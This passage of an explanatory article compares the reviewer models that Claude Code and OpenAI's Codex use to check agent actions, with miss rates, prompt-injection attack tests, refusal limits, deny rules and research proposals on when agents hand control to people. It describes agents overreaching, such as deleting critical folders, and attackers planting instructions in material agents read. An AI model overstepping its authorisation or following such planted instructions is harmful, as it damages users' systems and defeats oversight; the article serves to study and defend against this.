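| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more overreach through. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are overreach. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless calls and miss roughly one of the ten. With both stages, the reviewer would block about 40 harmless calls and miss about two of the ten. Avoiding about 810 needless blocks may be worth one extra miss if the missed action is a nuisance, but not if it wipes a live database.

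The harmless calls all came from Anthropic's employees, whose work may not resemble other users', and 52 cases of overreach are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, but the default in November was Claude Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ.

A later test suggests that better information helps the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so these rates aren't comparable with the 17% for real overreach.

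### A similar reviewer in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI added a reviewer to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that they gave the job to a separate model because developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

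Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces the sandbox, which usually covers the current project, and network access is off by default. The reviewer considers only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly requests to act outside the sandbox.

Trębacz et al. illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox without review. Under manual approval, users would have faced prompts for the other 720. Instead, the reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

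This reviewer also receives more information than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for users, lists the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results among the reviewer's evidence, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look things up as long as it changes nothing. It might therefore be able to check who owns job abc123, but it also reads the agent's own account of what it is doing.

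Published tests don't show which approach works better. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overreach cases and so missed 9.7%, compared with 17% for Anthropic's, but OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison on a narrower problem. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, used 72 scenarios in which material the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against Codex and an average of 0.09% succeeded against three Claude models. With the reviewers on, the rates fell to 5.83% and zero. Codex's reviewer therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded, while Claude Code's reviewer had almost none to stop. The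 results reflect the underlying models more than the two reviewers, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

### Do not wait indefinitely for a person

Both coding products mostly avoid the open-ended wait that Scerri and colleagues objected to, because the agent usually carries on after a refusal. It receives the reviewer's reason for blocking the action and looks for a safer way to continue. In the example of 10,000 calls, about 40 of the 48 blocked calls were harmless, so stopping for each would bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode is supposed to prevent.

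If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again. Approving the next action turns auto mode back on. At an error rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would mistakenly block 20 of about 5,000 harmless calls. Mistakes probably cluster, though, because Anthropic finds that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems.

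In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when refusals reached either limit, since there was nobody to ask. By November, it refused the action but let the agent keep working, so a few misjudged steps no longer end an overnight job. But the March rule was also meant to stop an agent that kept trying to do something its user wouldn't want, and each further attempt gives the reviewer another chance to approve it by mistake. Codex still interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

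These limits are simple counts, whereas Friday estimated how long a reply would take and how much harm the wait would do. But if a user has written a rule requiring approval for a certain command, Claude Code sets no time limit on that prompt, so a user who goes to lunch may come back to an idle agent. Such a delay usually matters less than it did for Friday, but it could matter a great deal if the agent were repairing a live website.

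### Do not treat silence as permission

An early version of Friday cancelled the group's weekly meeting because its user didn't reply in time. The later version still acted when its user didn't reply for a while, but it usually delayed the meeting.

Claude Code is stricter with the riskiest commands. If the agent in auto mode tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, a prompt in the terminal shows a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If the user doesn't answer, the program refuses the command and gives the agent instructions for what to do instead. After three prompts expire, the program refuses such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. The program is in effect estimating whether the user is there, which the 2002 model did with a probability distribution.

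The same principle applies when nobody is present from the start. By default, an unattended run of Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval and doesn't already have it. Claude Code also refuses an action if the reviewer returns no verdict. Codex reports a reviewer's timeout to the agent separately from a refusal, with a note that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe.

Refusing by default is safe only if doing nothing is safe, as it usually is when the command is a deletion. If an agent has taken a website down for an update and can't get permission to restart it, every minute of waiting does harm. A fixed rule doesn't account for that harm, whereas an agent following the classical model would compare it with the risk of acting. Anthropic's documentation doesn't report how often users would have approved the commands that expired, so the harm done by the countdown is unknown.

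### Buy time with steps the user can undo

Friday gained time by delaying meetings, which inconvenienced the other attendees. Coding agents often have less disruptive options. An agent can put its changes on a separate branch and open a pull request, which asks someone to accept them into the main project. By default, auto mode lets the agent open a pull request that matches the user's request but blocks it from merging one that no person has approved. The agent can work without waiting, and the reviewer can see the whole change instead of one command at a time.

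Anthropic reports that Nuro, which uses Claude Code, runs research agents overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning. It also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Those customers chose to use auto mode, so it may not explain the difference, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

Reversible steps also reduce an agent's need to know how good its decisions are. In the calendar example, asking is worth about 6.2, a correct action 10 and a wrong one −2, so the assistant should act alone only if it has at least a 68% chance of being right. Suppose it can instead put a cancelled meeting in a holding folder without telling the attendees. The user has an 80% chance of noticing a mistake in time, and correcting it reduces the outcome's value from 10 to 7.

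A wrong action is then worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 2, or 5.2, so acting alone is better than asking if the assistant has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If an assistant claims a 73% chance when the truth is 35%, both figures are above that threshold, and its overconfidence doesn't change its decision. But undo only helps when the user notices the mistake. If the user notices only 30% of mistakes, the threshold rises to 59%, and the same overconfidence makes the assistant act when it should ask.

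Developers also have to decide which steps count as reversible, and they can change their minds. In March, Anthropic said its reviewer would block pushes directly to a project's main branch. By November, auto mode allowed them by default, although the reviewer still checked their contents and blocked attempts to overwrite the project's history. A user can reverse an ordinary push, but colleagues may already have built on the changes.

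### Plan requests together

The Friday agent that delayed one meeting almost 50 times showed why an agent needs to plan ahead. Claude Code's closest equivalent is plan mode, in which the agent can read files and explore the project but normally can't edit anything until the user approves a plan. The user can edit the plan, send it back, approve it and check every later edit, or approve it and switch to auto mode. One request can therefore settle many choices while the user is still paying attention. Users reject far more plans than individual actions, but Anthropic has not shown that approving a plan leads to better results.

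Planning the work is also different from planning when to ask the user questions. Claude Code doesn't estimate how many questions a task will raise or save the user's attention for the important ones. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep going without clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. That reduces interruptions, but agents in benchmark tests already failed to ask about many missing details, and auto mode could make this worse.

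When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to extend the sandbox to cover specific folders and commands they know to be safe, instead of relying on the reviewer to approve them. This prevents requests that someone can foresee.

### Set limits that the agent cannot override

After Electric Elves went into use, some users wanted certain decisions always left to them, so the designers let them enter constraints.

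Claude Code offers several kinds of limits, some enforced more strictly than others. Anthropic's configuration guide describes the order in which they apply.

| Limit | What applies it | What can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| A statement in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying" | The reviewer, which rereads it at every check | A later message from the user, or the loss of the original message when the program shortens a long conversation |
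| A "soft deny" rule for the reviewer | The reviewer | A written exception, or a specific request from the user for that exact action |
| A "hard deny" rule for the reviewer | The reviewer | Nothing in auto mode; the user can leave auto mode or run the command personally |
| An "ask" rule in the permission settings | The surrounding code, before the reviewer sees the action | The user's approval of that prompt |
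| A "deny" rule in the permission settings | The surrounding code, before the reviewer sees the action | A change by whoever controls the settings |

When a user sets a limit in the conversation, the agent can't lift it by deciding for itself that the user's condition has been met. But because the limit exists only in the conversation, Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen. Code outside the model checks each proposed action against the rule, without using a model to guess what the user meant.

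Permissions are less absolute than prohibitions. Auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to let the agent run almost any code, because some of the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the reviewer. Trębacz and her co-authors found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had written such permissions for Codex. OpenAI also sets limits that individual employees can't relax. Codex must run inside a sandbox, where it can reach expected network destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

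Even firm limits depend on users choosing them well, and the people who wrote their own rules in Yan's experiment had the weakest protection.

### Who should decide when a person gets involved

Researchers disagree about how much of the classical approach to keep. In their November 2026 report for the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS) research community, Mirsky and colleagues call for extending transfer-of-control models to account for factors such as reversibility. The extended models would govern when a language-model agent acts, requests information, seeks authorisation or returns control.

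The holding-folder example shows how a model could include reversibility, but someone has to supply the probability that the user notices a mistake. Mirsky and her co-authors acknowledge that a model's guarantees may fail if the agent misunderstands language or a tool has unexpected effects. They also want users to be able to limit resources, tools and the scope of a task without listing every action, as existing methods for planning drone flights allow. They base these recommendations on earlier research and don't test a combined system.

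Feng and colleagues, in their work on levels of autonomy, start from the developer's choice instead of the individual decision. They define five levels by the user's role, and use the example of an agent that helps someone study the economic effects of generative AI:

| User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs the research, and the agent helps on request |
| Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
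| Consultant | The agent leads the research and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it can't continue or needs consent for a consequential action |
| Observer | The user can read a log and press an emergency stop, but can't otherwise intervene |

Claude Code fits this view fairly well, because the user can switch the same model between manual approval and auto mode with a keystroke. But choosing a level doesn't settle individual decisions. Feng and his co-authors leave open how an agent at the approver level can reliably recognise consequential actions.

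Under one proposal, an outside body would test agents and issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or working environment. Testers would first give the agent tasks without help, then increase a person's involvement until the agent succeeded often enough. This would measure how much help an agent needs, but not whether it asks for help at the right moments.

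Other researchers want to give users more direct control. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 systems and identified two mechanisms for transferring control. Interruption lets the user pause or stop the agent at any time, and takeover lets the user do part of the work directly. They suggest that regulators require such controls, so that developers can't remove them and people don't have to rely on the agent to decide when to involve the user.

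A stop button works even if the agent is badly overconfident, but only if someone is watching, so it can't help during an overnight run while the user is asleep. Stopping can also leave an action half finished, and the paper leaves open whether the agent should abort at once, complete the current step or undo earlier ones. The researchers analysed what interfaces offer and did not test whether users with these controls prevented more harm.

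*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that people must remain part of security decisions because a request often leaves out what the user would consider acceptable. No reviewer can recover information the user never gave. Results from Anthropic partly support this, since most of the misses Anthropic examined were errors about authorisation.

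Wang and her co-authors also draw on 21 production systems they examined as of April 2026. Of these, 16 let users limit an agent's reach, 15 asked for approval during the work and 14 let users write policies. They found none that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. That finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's auto mode, which was launched in March to do much the same thing.

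Their argument doesn't depend on that count, and they consider today's permission prompts tiring and poorly designed. They want software to decide the clear cases and people to decide the rest. Auto mode with a few "ask" rules comes close to this, but users have to know in advance which actions they will want to judge themselves.

In the table below, a design counts as tested only if someone has compared its decisions or results with a known standard. Use in a product doesn't qualify by itself.

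| | Early lesson or assumption | Current or proposed design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Buy time with low-cost steps | Branches, pull requests and sandboxes | In use; one small test of a system that holds file changes until the user accepts them |
| Kept | Let users set limits outside the agent's reasoning | Deny and ask rules in the surrounding code | In use; one experiment found that user-written rules gave weak protection |
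| Changed | Do not wait indefinitely | The agent tries another route after a refusal, and repeated refusals usually return control to a person | In use; in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent continued safely after four of seven refusals |
| Changed | Limit how long the agent waits, then let it decide | Silence leads to refusal for the riskiest commands | In use; no published outcome test |
| Changed | Plan handovers in advance | The user approves a written plan of the work | In use; rejection rates suggest attention but don't show better decisions |
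| Replaced | The agent's decision quality is known | A separate reviewer judges danger and authorisation | Tested; Anthropic's blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and missed 17% of 52 overreaching ones |
| Replaced | A person who replies is right | The reviewer checks most actions, and people check plans and selected actions | Partly tested; Anthropic's reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did |
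| Replaced | Designers can list the decisions | Review covers whatever falls outside a list of safe actions or a sandbox | In use; the reviewers' error rates don't cover actions that skip review |
| Not yet replaced | Designers can supply the model's inputs | Transfer-of-control models with terms for tool results, reversibility and permissions | Proposed |
| New | No direct equivalent | Autonomy certificates from an outside body | Proposed |
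| New | No direct equivalent | Legally required interruption and takeover controls | Controls in use; the legal requirement is only a proposal |
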